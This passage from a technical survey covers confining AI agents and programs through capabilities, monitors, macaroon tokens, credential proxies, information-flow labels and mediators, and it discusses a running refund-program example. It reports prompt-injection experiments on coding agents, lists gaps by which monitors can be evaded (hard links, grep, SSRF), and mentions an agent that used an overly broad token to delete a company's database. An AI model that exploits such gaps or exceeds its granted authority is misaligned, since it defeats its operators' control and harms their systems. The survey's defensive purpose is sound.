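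The limits on processor time and outgoing requests apply to each call of the child. If the caller and the child's configuration both set a limit, the lower one applies. A program limited to 20 requests per call can still make 20,000 if it is called a thousand times, so a daily cap requires counting requests across calls. Cloudflare charges $0.002 for each different child per day beyond the first 1,000 a month. A million single-use programs in a month would cost about $2,000, plus processor time and requests.

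### CapScope: different rights for each agent

A coding agent needs a shell and ordinary files, so its operator can rarely replace everything with a few narrow functions. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, present CapScope, a filter that checks each of an agent's tool calls. They define a capability as a pair

c = (e, φ),

where e is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test that returns true or false for the arguments of a call. A capability covers a call to tool t with arguments a when the tool's effect type is e and φ(a) is true. CapScope refuses any call that no capability covers.

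For example, a write capability for the folder `src` allows writes to `src/parser.py` but not to `src/../.env`, because CapScope works out the real path before checking it. An execute capability for the test program `pytest` does not allow `pytest && curl ...`, because CapScope splits a compound command and checks every part.

Bouras and colleagues use the word "capability" more loosely than Cloudflare does. The agent still names files with ordinary strings, and CapScope looks up the agent's rights in a table that the agent can't change. They call the result a reference monitor and distinguish it from a system of unforgeable references.

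CapScope sets the rights in two stages. Before anyone opens a project file, a language model reads the user's request and the names of the files, and proposes what the whole task will need. Ordinary code checks the proposal and fixes it as a ceiling. When the main agent later hands work to a subagent, it requests rights for it, and CapScope keeps a requested capability (e, φ′) only if the ceiling contains some (e, φ) such that

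φ′(a) implies φ(a) for every a.

This is attenuation again, with a separate set of rights for each agent. Suppose one agent runs the tests and another repairs the code, and an attacker plants an instruction in the test output to change `src/auth/keys.py`. A single policy for the whole task would have to allow the change, because the repairing agent needs to write in `src`. Under CapScope, the agent that reads the instruction has no right to write.

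To test this, Bouras and colleagues gave agents five small Python repairs and hid instructions in five kinds of text, such as project documentation, source comments and test output. The instructions asked for plausible actions that the repair did not need. They ran each setup 75 times, always with the model qwen3.5-flash.

| Setup | Runs where the attack took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time, seconds |
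|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 |
| One policy per task | 33 | 68 | 194 |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 |

The list of forbidden actions barely helped, because the attacks involved ordinary project work that nobody would have thought to forbid. Under CapScope, the agents attempted the injected action in 34 runs, so the model had not become harder to fool. All three successful attacks came from a file of agent instructions that the main agent reads. Text in that file can influence which rights the main agent requests for other agents, and the ceiling may allow those rights.

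CapScope more than doubled the mean time. Agents spent some of the extra time trying again after a refusal, and in 27 of those 34 runs they requested the injected action more than once. Bouras and colleagues note that choosing rights for subagents and starting them may also have taken time, but they did not measure how much each cause contributed. Five runs hit the 900-second limit, but the mean would be about 274 seconds even without them. Of the seven failed repairs, only two failed because the ceiling left out a right that the repair needed.

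The experiment covers one model and very small projects, and CapScope has gaps that a larger project would expose. `pytest` runs the project's own code, which can do things that don't appear in any tool call. Search commands such as `grep` can read files outside the agent's read capability. Bouras and colleagues therefore also recommend running the whole process in an ordinary sandbox.

### Tether: rules that depend on earlier actions

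CapScope gives the same answer to the same call every time, but some limits require a record of earlier actions. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may upload a status report but not a company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second.

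It does so by attaching a label to every file. Take two labels, with Public below Sensitive, and write ℓ(f) for the label of file f and T for the highest label of anything the agent has read. Slightly simplified, Tether applies these updates:

- Reading f changes T to max(T, ℓ(f)).
- Writing to f changes ℓ(f) to max(ℓ(f), T).
- Copying f to g changes ℓ(g) to ℓ(f).

Uploading f to an outside address then requires max(T, ℓ(f)) = Public. The labels follow the data through any number of copies, so the agent can't get around this requirement by passing the inventory through ten temporary files.

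Tether finds out what a command does by running it on a disposable layer over the real files and recording its system calls. A proxy holds each outgoing request and releases it if the policy allows everything the command has done so far. When the command ends, Tether either copies the command's changes to the real files or discards them. This also works for a Python script whose connections can't be predicted from its text.

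System calls show which files a process opened, but not what it did with them. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, so it may refuse a write even when no data moved between them.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope and interrupted 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews each command, stopped 91.6% of the attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave auto mode Tether's policy in writing, it interrupted just 3.5% of the harmless runs but stopped only 89.2% of the attacks.

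The perfect score covers only runs counted as within scope, which leaves out those with background processes or database queries. Tether can block these operations entirely but can't follow them in detail. Sistla and colleagues count 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other as depending on what the content means, such as when an agent writes harmful code into a file it may edit, and no rule about data flow stops those. They also refined their policy by trying drafts on runs from the benchmarks, so new tasks might produce more false alarms.

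Even a 4.7% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, Tether would stop that one and about 47 harmless ones, so 98% of its interruptions would be false alarms. Many of the 74 refusals were reasonable, though. In 50 of them, the agent had tried to change a protected file that its task did not mention. Another 17 came from commands such as a search of the whole disk, which opens secret files even if the agent isn't looking for them.

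The recorder is part of Tether's trusted base. Tether's rules come with proofs in Lean, but the proofs assume an accurate record. When Sistla and colleagues had a language model try to get around an early version of the recorder, 40% of the attacks succeeded, partly because the recorder missed hard links, which are second names for the same file. After they fixed such gaps, no attacks succeeded against the third version. The current recorder is also slow, and it can read encrypted web traffic only when that traffic goes to the simulated servers used in the experiments.

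### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's actions and can only halt the program. They are all safety properties, rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". Let P be the set of runs that a rule accepts. The rule is a safety property if every run s outside P has a finite beginning u such that

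u followed by v is outside P, for every continuation v.

Each violation happens at a definite point, and nothing the program does later can repair it. When the monitor decides whether to halt the program, it can use only u, the run so far. Halting there cuts off every run that begins with u, so it is justified only if all of them would break the rule. If a bad run has no such point, the monitor is never justified in halting it.

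The refund limit is a safety property. The monitor keeps the total r(o) already paid on each order, and when the program requests a further x euros, it checks that

r(o) + x ≤ 50.

If the condition holds, the monitor adds x to r(o); otherwise, it halts the program. After a €30 refund, the monitor would allow another refund of €20 but not €21. Basin et al. (2012) note that rules based on a program's history, such as this one, belong to Schneider's class.

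A monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce the rule "every customer with a valid complaint eventually gets a refund", because however long a customer has waited, the program might still pay tomorrow. Adding a 14-day deadline lets the monitor tell when the rule is broken, but halting the program on the fourteenth day doesn't pay the customer. Basin et al. extend Schneider's theory to cover events that a monitor can observe but not prevent, such as the passing of time.

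Some secrecy rules also fall outside the class, because no single run can violate them. Suppose the program refunds orders in a sequence that depends on a secret. An observer would have to compare runs with different secrets to find the connection. Sistla and colleagues name this as a limit of Tether, whose labels follow copied data but not every indirect influence.

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can do more than halt the program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action of their own. Suppose every refund must have a log entry, and the program pays first and writes the entry afterward. If a monitor that can only halt allows the payment, the program may crash before writing the entry. If it halts the program instead, it may stop one that would have behaved correctly. An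 edit automaton can suppress the payment and insert it only after the program writes the log entry.

This works only if the program can continue without the result of the action. If the refund program needs the payment company's receipt number for its log entry, the monitor waits for the entry while the program waits for the receipt number, and neither can proceed.

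## Carrying the limits from one machine to another

A monitor on the shop's server can stop the refund program from sending a request, but it can't control what another machine does with a request that gets through. The receiving service has no record of the sandbox, the manifest or the grant, so it carries out any request that the attached credential allows. PocketOS lost its database this way, after an agent found a token that covered the whole account. To make a limit hold on another machine, the operator has to build it into the credential or the receiving service.

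### Shared accounts and task credentials

The easiest arrangement is for all of a company's programs to share one service account (an account that belongs to software). If 12 programs each need five permissions, with no overlap, the shared account needs all 60. Each program then needs only 5 of the 60 permissions it runs with, a precision of about 8%. The logs show which account was used but not which program used it, and if the account's key leaks, replacing it interrupts all 12 programs.

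A credential made for one task carries only that task's permissions and expires soon after. AWS can issue one on request. The caller names a role, which is a set of permissions, and attaches a narrower policy. The temporary credential allows only what both permit. But the caller has to contact AWS for every such credential, so an agent that hands small jobs to other programs would need to do this for each job. Many services cannot issue narrower credentials at all.

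### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. The token relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short fixed-length value. Nobody can compute the value without the key, or recover the key from the value.

The service that will receive the requests chooses a secret key K and an identifier id, and computes

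s₀ = HMAC(K, id).

Each limit is a line of text called a caveat, such as `merchant = 417`. Whoever adds caveat number i, written cᵢ, uses the previous value as the key:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ).

A macaroon with n caveats consists of the identifier, the caveats and the last value, sₙ, which serves as its signature. Anyone who holds sₙ can add another caveat by using sₙ as the key. To remove the last caveat, the holder would need sₙ₋₁, the key that produced sₙ, and nobody can recover that key from sₙ. If the holder just deletes a caveat from the list, the signature no longer matches.

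To check a macaroon, the service looks up K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with the signature. It then checks that the request meets every caveat. Adding "at most €100" to a token already limited to "at most €50" therefore changes nothing. A caveat the service doesn't recognize counts as unmet, so a misspelled caveat makes the token useless instead of too powerful. L3M's `restrict` operation narrows grants in a similar way inside one harness, while macaroons work between companies that share no software.

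### The refund program's token

Suppose the marketplace runs the refund service on its own servers and accepts macaroons. The token for the refund program could grow like this:

| Added by | Text | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Refund service | id: `shop-token-31` | s₀ = HMAC(K, id) |
| Refund service | `merchant = 417` | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) |
| Shop's owner | `action = refund` | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) |
| Shop's owner | `total per order <= 50 EUR` | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, c₃) |
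| Shop's owner | `orders per day <= 40` | s₄ = HMAC(s₃, c₄) |
| Shop's owner | `time < 2026-12-06 00:00 UTC` | s₅ = HMAC(s₄, c₅) |

The program receives the identifier, the five caveats and s₅. If it requests an €80 refund, the signature is valid but the third caveat fails. Before handing one order to a helper program, it can add `order = 8812` and a two-minute expiry. The owner must keep s₁ away from the program, because anyone with s₁ can use the shop's original token without the later caveats.

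The token states the limits, but the refund service has to keep the counts. It should count by the token's identifier, not its signature, because the program can get a new valid signature each time it adds a harmless caveat, such as an expiry in 2030. If every signature had its own counter, the program could refund 40 orders with each one.

A caveat can also require confirmation from a third service. If the owner wants an outside firm to check each refund for fraud, the owner picks a fresh key r and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat. The firm can decrypt one, along with the condition it has to check, and the refund service can decrypt the other. If the firm is satisfied, it uses r to make a second macaroon, perhaps valid for a few seconds. The program ties this macaroon to the first and then sends both, so that a dishonest service that receives the pair can't use the confirmation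 elsewhere. The refund service and the fraud firm need no relationship with each other.

These operations are fast. In a JavaScript version running on a server, adding a caveat took 56 microseconds and verifying a macaroon took 69. In a test application, checking a macaroon with four caveats added about 0.47 milliseconds to each request. With HMAC, only the issuing service can check a token, because anyone who has the key to verify it can also forge it. Birgisson and colleagues also considered public-key signatures, which anyone can verify, but their version needs a new key pair at each step, and generating one took 54 milliseconds.

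A thief can still use a stolen macaroon within its caveats. Macaroons also lack a standard. Madden (2024) lists this among the reasons not to use them, but shows how they can work with OAuth, the common protocol for giving one service limited access to another.

### Cloud and Kubernetes permissions

Most companies instead keep permissions in a table on the receiving side, attached to an account or role. AWS lets an administrator put a permissions boundary on a role. The boundary grants no permissions itself, but it limits what the role's own policy can grant. A company could let a coding agent create roles for the programs it writes, as long as every new role has this boundary. The agent then writes M, the request, and the boundary acts as P, the operator's policy.

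AWS can check which action a program takes on which resource, and conditions such as the time or the caller's network address. It can't check a rule about refunds, because a refund isn't one of the actions or resources it defines. If the shop keeps refunds in a database on AWS, a program with permission to change a refund record can generally write any amount in it. AWS also attaches limits to a role or a resource, so programs that share a role share its limits. Birgisson and colleagues make this point about Amazon's S3 storage service, where policies with detailed conditions apply to a whole container of files. With macaroons, each token could have its own conditions.

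Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, uses role-based access control. An administrator writes a role that lists verbs and kinds of objects, then binds it to a service account. The following role lets a program read one settings file:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata: {namespace: shop-417, name: refund-handler}
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
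  resources: ["configmaps"]
  resourceNames: ["refund-settings"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

The namespace is a named section of the cluster. Roles can only add permissions, and Kubernetes normally stops people from creating a role with permissions they don't have, which is a form of attenuation.

These rules cover requests to Kubernetes itself, but not what the refund program sends to the refund service, even if both run on the same cluster. Some permissions also grant far more authority than their names suggest. A program that can create pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs containers, can start one that uses any service account or reads any stored password in the namespace. An operator who grants "create pods" so that a program can run a nightly job may therefore give it the authority of every other program in that namespace.

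### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988) tells the story of the compiler and the billing file in *The Confused Deputy*, calling it "a nearly true story". It happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a Fortran compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. SYSX also held the customers' billing records, in a file called BILL. One user gave BILL as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the billing records were lost.

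The compiler's code was correct until Tymshare granted the license. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had a right to write there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

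Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's. Some applications soon needed more than two choices, and the system had kinds of authority that didn't involve files. At one point, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained 14 "and"s and "or"s.

The compiler ran with two sets of permissions, the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which one it was using to open a file. With capabilities, the user passes the compiler a reference to the output file, and the compiler holds a separate reference to STAT. A user without a reference to BILL can't pass BILL as the output file.

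The refund service can be confused in the same way. It holds the key to the payment company and receives order numbers from many merchants' programs. An order number, like the name BILL, identifies something without showing that the sender has any right to act on it. If the service refunds any order whose number it receives, the program for merchant 417 can refund another merchant's orders. The token prevents this only if the service checks that the order belongs to the merchant named in the token, not just that the token is valid.

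In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, and formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will create confusable deputies "at superhuman rates". Semgrep is a security vendor, but the reasoning is sound, since an agent often reads strangers' text while holding its user's rights.

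### Computing a program's reach

An operator can look for deputies by working out everything a program can cause through the services it may call. Let A₀ be the requests that its grant allows, and let R(A) be everything that services do in response to the requests in A. Then

Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ∪ R(Aₖ),

and the operator repeats the step until it adds nothing new. If there are finitely many kinds of request, the process must end.

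Say the marketplace has four services, and the grant lets the program use two of them:

- The refund service pays customers and has the mail service send them receipts. It takes its limit per order from the configuration service.
- The report service makes a PDF and includes an image from any web address the caller supplies.
- The configuration service changes a setting when any machine on the internal network opens an address such as `/set?refund-limit=5000`.
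- The mail service sends messages for the refund service.

| Step | What the program can newly cause | How |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | Refunds up to €50 per order; PDF reports | Its grant |
| 1 | Receipts by e-mail; changes to any setting | The refund service; an "image" address that points to the configuration service |
| 2 | Refunds up to €5,000 per order | The refund service reads the new limit |
| 3 | Nothing | |

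The grant names two services, but the program can affect all four. At the mail service it can only trigger receipts. At the configuration service it can raise its own limit, after which 40 refunds a day can cost €200,000 (40 × €5,000) instead of €2,000. A search that only followed the connections between services would find the configuration service but could miss the larger refunds, because the refund service was already on the list. Security engineers call the trick with the image address server-side request forgery.

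The marketplace could fix this in three places. The configuration service could require its own credential. The report service could fetch images with the caller's token, which doesn't cover settings. Or the refund service could take the limit from the token, where the program can't raise it. The calculation depends on how well the operator knows what each service will do for a caller. If another company runs the service, it is safest to assume that it will do anything it can.

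### Expiry and revocation

An operator who discovers a fault in the refund program wants to cancel its token. If the token simply expires after a lifetime L, and the receiving service's clock may be slow by up to ε, the token can keep working for almost L + ε after the decision. The operator can also send a message that cancels it. If that message takes time d to arrive, the remaining exposure is at most

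min(L + ε, d).

When the service is unreachable, d has no limit, and only the expiry limits how long the token works. With a lifetime of five minutes and a clock error of 30 seconds, the token stops working within five and a half minutes, but the program has to renew it 288 times a day and stop whenever it can't reach the issuer for five minutes.

The service can instead check the token with a revocation server before each refund. If that server doesn't respond, the service must either refuse the refund or issue it without the check. Refusing is safer for refunds, because a customer can wait an hour and an attacker can't keep using a canceled token by cutting the connection to the revocation server.

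Birgisson and colleagues list short lifetimes, freshness checks, revocation records and split credentials as the usual methods of revoking credentials, and macaroons support all of them. If the service stores each K in a database, deleting one K cancels the token and every token derived from it, once the deletion reaches all the service's machines. They also point out that old tokens can come to permit more than they did when they were issued. If a read-only storage service adds a delete operation, a token that doesn't mention operations will permit deletion unless the service refuses deletion for older tokens.

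Permission can also end after a service accepts a request but before it acts on it. The refund service might accept a request at 11:58, put it in a queue and pay at 12:03, although the token expired at noon. For a cancellation to take effect, the service has to check again immediately before paying. Designs like these are easy to get wrong. *On Secure Distributed Implementations of Dynamic Access Control* (2008) formally analysed a state-of-the-art capability system for distributed storage and found several subtle problems that could make it incorrect.

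A short lifetime also does little to limit a program that acts fast. The refund program could spend its whole €2,000 in the first minute, so the daily cap protects the shop better than any expiry time.

### Ending a permission when the work ends

A time limit is a crude way to decide when a program no longer needs a permission. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies coding agents that keep access to a resource after the part of the task that required it. Its proposed monitor, PORTICO, works from a written contract that lists which permissions the agent starts with, which it may request later, which events end each extra permission, and what is always forbidden.

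In one example, an agent adds a timeout option to a program:

1. It starts with access to one source file, that file's test and the command that runs the test.
2. It requests access to a second file, `src/serialization.py`. A rule in the contract allows this, so PORTICO issues handles for reading and writing the file.
3. The agent edits the file through the handles.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the agent's list of tools.
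5. If the agent tries an old handle, the attempt fails.

PORTICO ran the tests itself, so it doesn't have to rely on what the agent reports. The agent can't end or extend a permission by sending a message that it has finished.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical version that never canceled anything. In ten runs, both completed every task and stayed within the contract until the extra permission should have ended. The agent then tried to read the file again. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the other version allowed all ten. In six scripted cases where the agent tried to write through an old handle, PORTICO stopped all six writes and the other version stopped none. Six further cases with a live model, covering files, Git and network connections, gave the same result.

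These results confirm that the mechanism works, but they follow almost directly from the design, since only one version cancels handles. They don't show how often an agent would misuse a leftover permission if nobody prompted it to.

In wider tests, PORTICO's limits kept some tasks from being completed. On a set of ordinary coding tasks, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permitted tools. A version that couldn't grant anything after the start completed only 21%. On real projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs, while the version without cancellation completed them all. Some contracts ended a permission too early or gave the agent no trusted way to get it back, and sometimes the model didn't ask again. PORTICO recorded no violations, but the same contracts defined both what it enforced and what counted as a violation.

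All of this happened inside one harness that handled one request at a time. If the refund service ran outside it, the event that ends a permission would have to reach the service as a message, with the same delay d as any other cancellation.

### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

Many services accept only a plain secret key, with no way to limit what it permits. The operator can still keep the key away from the program by putting it in a proxy outside the sandbox. In Docker's sandboxes for AI agents, as *Manage credentials* describes, the program sees only a placeholder, such as the text `proxy-managed`. The proxy intercepts each request the program sends, checks whether the destination is on the list for that key, writes the real key into the request and forwards it.

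Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* explains that an agent following an injected instruction can print every key in its environment and send them to an attacker. With a proxy, the attacker gets placeholders that don't work anywhere else. The agent at PocketOS would have found a placeholder in that unrelated file.

It might still have deleted the database, because a proxy that adds the key to every request for Railway's servers would have added the key to the deletion request too. The proxy is a deputy in Hardy's sense, since it holds the authority and the program chooses the request. Narrower rules help. In an example from fnox's *Credential proxy*, the proxy adds a GitHub token only to requests that use one of three HTTP methods and concern one owner's repositories. But a rule about methods and paths can't limit the amount of a refund, because the amount is usually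 in the body of the request.

Docker's documentation describes other gaps:

- The proxy adds keys only to encrypted requests. It forwards unencrypted ones without the key, but also without removing any credentials the program has put in them.
- A service may repeat the key in its answer, for instance in an error message. For custom secrets, the proxy masks the key in several common encodings, but it doesn't inspect WebSocket messages and can miss a key that the service splits across fields.
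- Keys for standard services are available to every sandbox unless the user restricts them to one.
- If the proxy fetches a standard service's key from a password manager, it keeps a copy for 55 minutes by default, so it may go on using the old key after someone changes it there.

Docker can also give the sandbox access to the user's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and signs messages with them. Code in the sandbox can't copy a private key but can request signatures, so it may be able to sign a commit in the user's name. The signature remains valid after the sandbox is gone.

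An operator can use a proxy and macaroons together. The proxy keeps the token from being copied, and the macaroon's caveats limit what the program can do with it.

### Labels that follow data between machines

A credential controls which requests a program can make, but not which data influence those requests. Tether's labels control that influence on one machine. *Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières, 2008) describes DStar, a system that extends labels across a network.

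A label in DStar is a set of categories. A secrecy category restricts who may receive data, and an integrity category restricts who may have produced them. Information with label L₁ can flow to a process with label L₂ only if

L₂ contains every secrecy category in L₁, and L₁ contains every integrity category in L₂.

A process that owns a category can ignore that category's restrictions. Any process can create a category and then owns it, so the system needs no central administrator.

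Each machine runs an exporter, the only program on it that sends DStar messages over the network. When a process sends a message, the operating system checks the process's label against the message's. The exporter then checks signed certificates to confirm that the owners of the message's secrecy categories trust the exporter on the other machine. If they do, it encrypts and sends the message. The receiving exporter translates the message's label into the form its own operating system uses, and that system delivers the message only to a process whose label allows it.

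The DStar paper's running example is PayMaxx, a payroll company from whose website an attacker could download 100,000 tax forms. With DStar, the database puts a separate secrecy category on each employee's data. The code that produces the tax form can read one employee's data but owns no secrecy category, so it can send its output only to a front-end program that returns it to that employee's browser. Even if the code is hostile, it can't reveal the form to anyone else. The certificates that let a front-end machine handle a user's data last only a few minutes, so a compromised machine endangers only its current and recent users.

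Zeldovich and colleagues built such a web server on HiStar, an operating system that enforces labels, and compared it with the usual Apache server on Linux. In one test, the servers produced a two-page PDF for each request, and in the other they returned a small text file.

| Web server | PDFs per second | Delay per PDF, ms | Text files per second | Delay per text file, ms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
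| Apache on Linux | 7.6 | 137 | 110.3 | 15.7 |
| HiStar, one machine | 6.3 | 161 | 37.8 | 30.8 |
| HiStar with DStar, one machine | 5.2 | 194 | 17.0 | 63.0 |
| HiStar with DStar, several machines | Depends on number | 511 | Depends on number | 345 |

On one machine, DStar produced 32% fewer PDFs and 85% fewer text files than Apache. When DStar ran across several machines, a text file took 22 times as long as it did with Apache on one machine. The overhead matters less when each request involves a lot of computation. Adding machines increased the number of requests per second in both tests.

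The exporter, about 3,700 lines of code, is part of the trusted base, and an attacker who controls it can read or change everything that passes through it. DStar can run on Linux, but Linux doesn't enforce labels, so all the software on a Linux machine has to be trustworthy. Programs can also leak data through side effects such as timing. Zeldovich and colleagues calculate that a hidden channel of 1,000 bits per second would take almost a day to leak 100,000 records of 100 bytes each. That rate would be acceptable for PayMaxx but not for a military system.

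For the refund program, integrity categories matter more than secrecy categories. The refund service could accept only messages with an integrity category that the shop gives to its own order records. Customer complaints don't have that category, so a process that reads one loses the category and can no longer send messages to the refund service. This would stop an injected sentence from causing a payment, but it would also stop every legitimate refund, because the program has to read complaints. To allow a refund, a component that owns the category has to check the program's request and add the category to it.

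## Separating the program that decides from the component that acts

A mediator is a fixed, trusted component that alone can perform certain effects. The refund program decides what to request, and the mediator checks each request and carries out the approved ones. Remote login software has used a similar division for more than twenty years.

### OpenSSH

OpenSSH lets people log in to another computer over a network. Its server used to handle each connection in a separate process that ran as the superuser, the Unix account with rights over everything, until the user logged out. Only a few operations needed those rights, such as checking passwords and signing with the server's private key. But a bug anywhere in the process, including the code that read packets from people who had not logged in, could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

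In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they split this process in two. The monitor keeps the superuser's rights. Its child handles all the network traffic, runs under an otherwise unused account and sees an empty directory as its entire file system. The two communicate through a socket, a two-way channel between processes. A login with a password has four steps:

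1. The child asks the monitor for the numbers it needs to set up encryption and for a signature that proves the server's identity. The monitor answers each request once and never hands over the private key.
2. The child asks whether the user name is valid.
3. The child passes on the password, and the monitor checks it.
4. If the password is correct, the child hands its state to the monitor and exits. The monitor then starts a new child with that user's rights.

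The monitor accepts only the requests that belong to the current step, and it shuts down if it receives any other. It can enforce this order because it checks the password itself and so has the result of the login. A sandbox around the undivided server couldn't enforce the order because it wouldn't have that result.

Provos and colleagues examined five flaws in earlier versions of OpenSSH that had let attackers become the superuser. Three required no login: an overflow in the code for network packets, a bug in the compression library zlib, and an error in challenge-response login. The other two, in the code for channels and for Kerberos tickets, required a valid login. After the split, all five flaws are in code that runs in the child process. An attacker who exploits one gets either an account with almost no rights or the rights of a user they have already logged in as. The team built the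 split before some of these flaws were known, so it couldn't have been designed around them.

Separating privileges in OpenSSH required changing about 950 of its 44,000 lines and adding about 3,000. The time for a login without compression rose from 0.767 to 0.774 seconds. After the change, 17,589 lines ran without special privileges and 8,391 still ran with them, including the parts of outside libraries that the server uses. If bugs are spread evenly through the code, about two thirds of new ones would no longer give an attacker extra privileges.

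OpenSSH later made the split mandatory, but the split can't limit the damage from a flaw in the privileged part. In 2024 the security company Qualys found one that let an attacker run code as the superuser without logging in. According to the advisory published by Openwall (2024), a programmer had accidentally removed a line that made an error-handling function safe, and that function ran in privileged code outside any sandbox. Qualys' *The regreSSHion Bug* calls it the first such flaw in OpenSSH in nearly two decades.

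### Proposing and committing

OpenSSH's monitor mainly checks whether the child may make a given type of request at that moment. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a stricter division for generated code, in which the mediator also checks that the effect is the one somebody asked for.

Hu and colleagues use the example of a disk driver that a language model rewrites for each machine. They assume that the model may be hostile and that nobody can take back a command once the disk has received it. Proof-carrying code would need a new proof for every rewrite, and the proof could fail silently if its model of the hardware was wrong. They therefore allow the driver only to propose commands, and the mediator performs a command only if the specification would have produced it.

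The specification describes what each request from the kernel should lead to. For a write, the request fixes the type of command, the disk address, the length and the memory buffer that holds the data. The driver chooses only a free slot in the disk's queue. After the mediator passes it a request, four steps follow:

1. **Observe.** The driver asks for the information it may see, such as which slots are free. The mediator also gives it a token that it can't forge, tied to this request and this version of the information, with an expiry time.
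2. **Propose.** The driver submits one command with the token.
3. **Validate.** The mediator takes a lock, so that nothing else changes during the check. It rejects the command if the token is out of date or already used. It then works out the fixed fields from the kernel's request, compares them with the proposal, and checks that the chosen slot is free. The token is now spent, whatever the result.
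4. **Commit.** The mediator sends the command to the disk, reads the actual result and records it. The specification allows three results for a write: success, an error that changes nothing, and a partial write.

Suppose the kernel asks for a write to blocks 100 to 107 from buffer B, but the driver proposes a write of the same length from the same buffer, starting at block 200. The slot is free and 200 is a legal address. An IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device can access, would let the device read B because that buffer is authorized, but it doesn't check disk addresses. A monitor that has only rules for which commands are safe has no requested address to compare with 200, and the test suite may never have tried that block. The mediator has both the requested and proposed addresses. It refuses the command because they differ, so the disk's contents don't change.

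If e₁, …, eₙ are the effects the mediator has committed so far, the design should guarantee that

(e₁, …, eₙ) is the beginning of some sequence that the specification allows.

This is a safety property in Schneider's sense. It holds only if the specification is correct, the mediator's code works and no effect can bypass the mediator. Hu and colleagues call their work a position paper, and it has no implementation, measurements or machine-checked proof, so nobody yet knows how large the mediator would be or how much delay it would add.

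They compare their design with others by asking when a system checks and what it checks.

| When the check happens | Is the effect permitted? | Is it the effect the specification calls for? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run, and again for each new version of the code | Lists of allowed operations; the eBPF verifier | Proofs about the code; tests derived from the specification |
| At each effect, whatever version is running | System-call filters, WASI and other sandboxes; monitors for device safety | Hu and colleagues' mediator |

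The boundaries between the table's cells are not sharp. Hu and colleagues list proof-carrying code under correctness, although Necula and Lee used it to prove which memory a program may access, which is a question of permission. CapScope and Tether check permission at each effect. Hu and colleagues note that such a system would become a mediator if it kept the original request and checked each effect against the full specification.

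### When mediation is possible

A mediator needs certain information about each effect, and some systems don't provide it. Hu and colleagues give six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Each effect shows which operation it belongs to | A write to a directory block could be part of creating, deleting or renaming a folder |
| Observability of inputs | The mediator can see everything the rule depends on | The rule depends on who made the request, but the disk sees only block addresses |
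| Correlatability | The mediator can group effects by operation and recover their order | Writes from several operations arrive mixed together, without labels |
| Completeness | Every outside change passes through the mediator | A driver shares memory with the kernel and changes it directly |
| Enumerable outcomes | The specification lists every possible result | A device returns a result that nobody planned for |
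| Explicit durability | The program has to ask for data to survive a crash | A write succeeds, but the power fails before the data reaches permanent storage |

Legibility, observability and correlatability depend on the level at which the mediator works. A file system mediator can check a request to create a folder if it receives that request along with the user's identity. If it receives only the resulting block writes, it has to reconstruct the operation, which means reimplementing much of the file system. Hu and colleagues therefore want the mediator to work at the same level as the specification. The other three conditions depend on how well engineers build the surrounding system.

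It is hard to confirm that a mediator covers every route to what it protects. *Matoi* (2026), a study of authorization for AI agents, points out that a guard can appear in a system's diagram and still fail to start or miss a route to the data. Its tests run a gateway and several workers as real processes, then check which database records changed. An operator could test the refund program's mediator the same way, by trying every known route to the payment company and comparing the company's ledger with the mediator's log.

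### A mediator for refunds

The marketplace's refund service can act as the mediator, because it already holds the payment company's key. Suppose a customer asks for €40 back on order 8812, and the refund program proposes a €40 refund on order 8821. The proposal passes every check in the grant, because order 8821 also belongs to the shop, nobody has refunded it before, and the program has refunded only a few orders today. A mediator that has the customer's request compares the two order numbers and refuses the refund because they differ.

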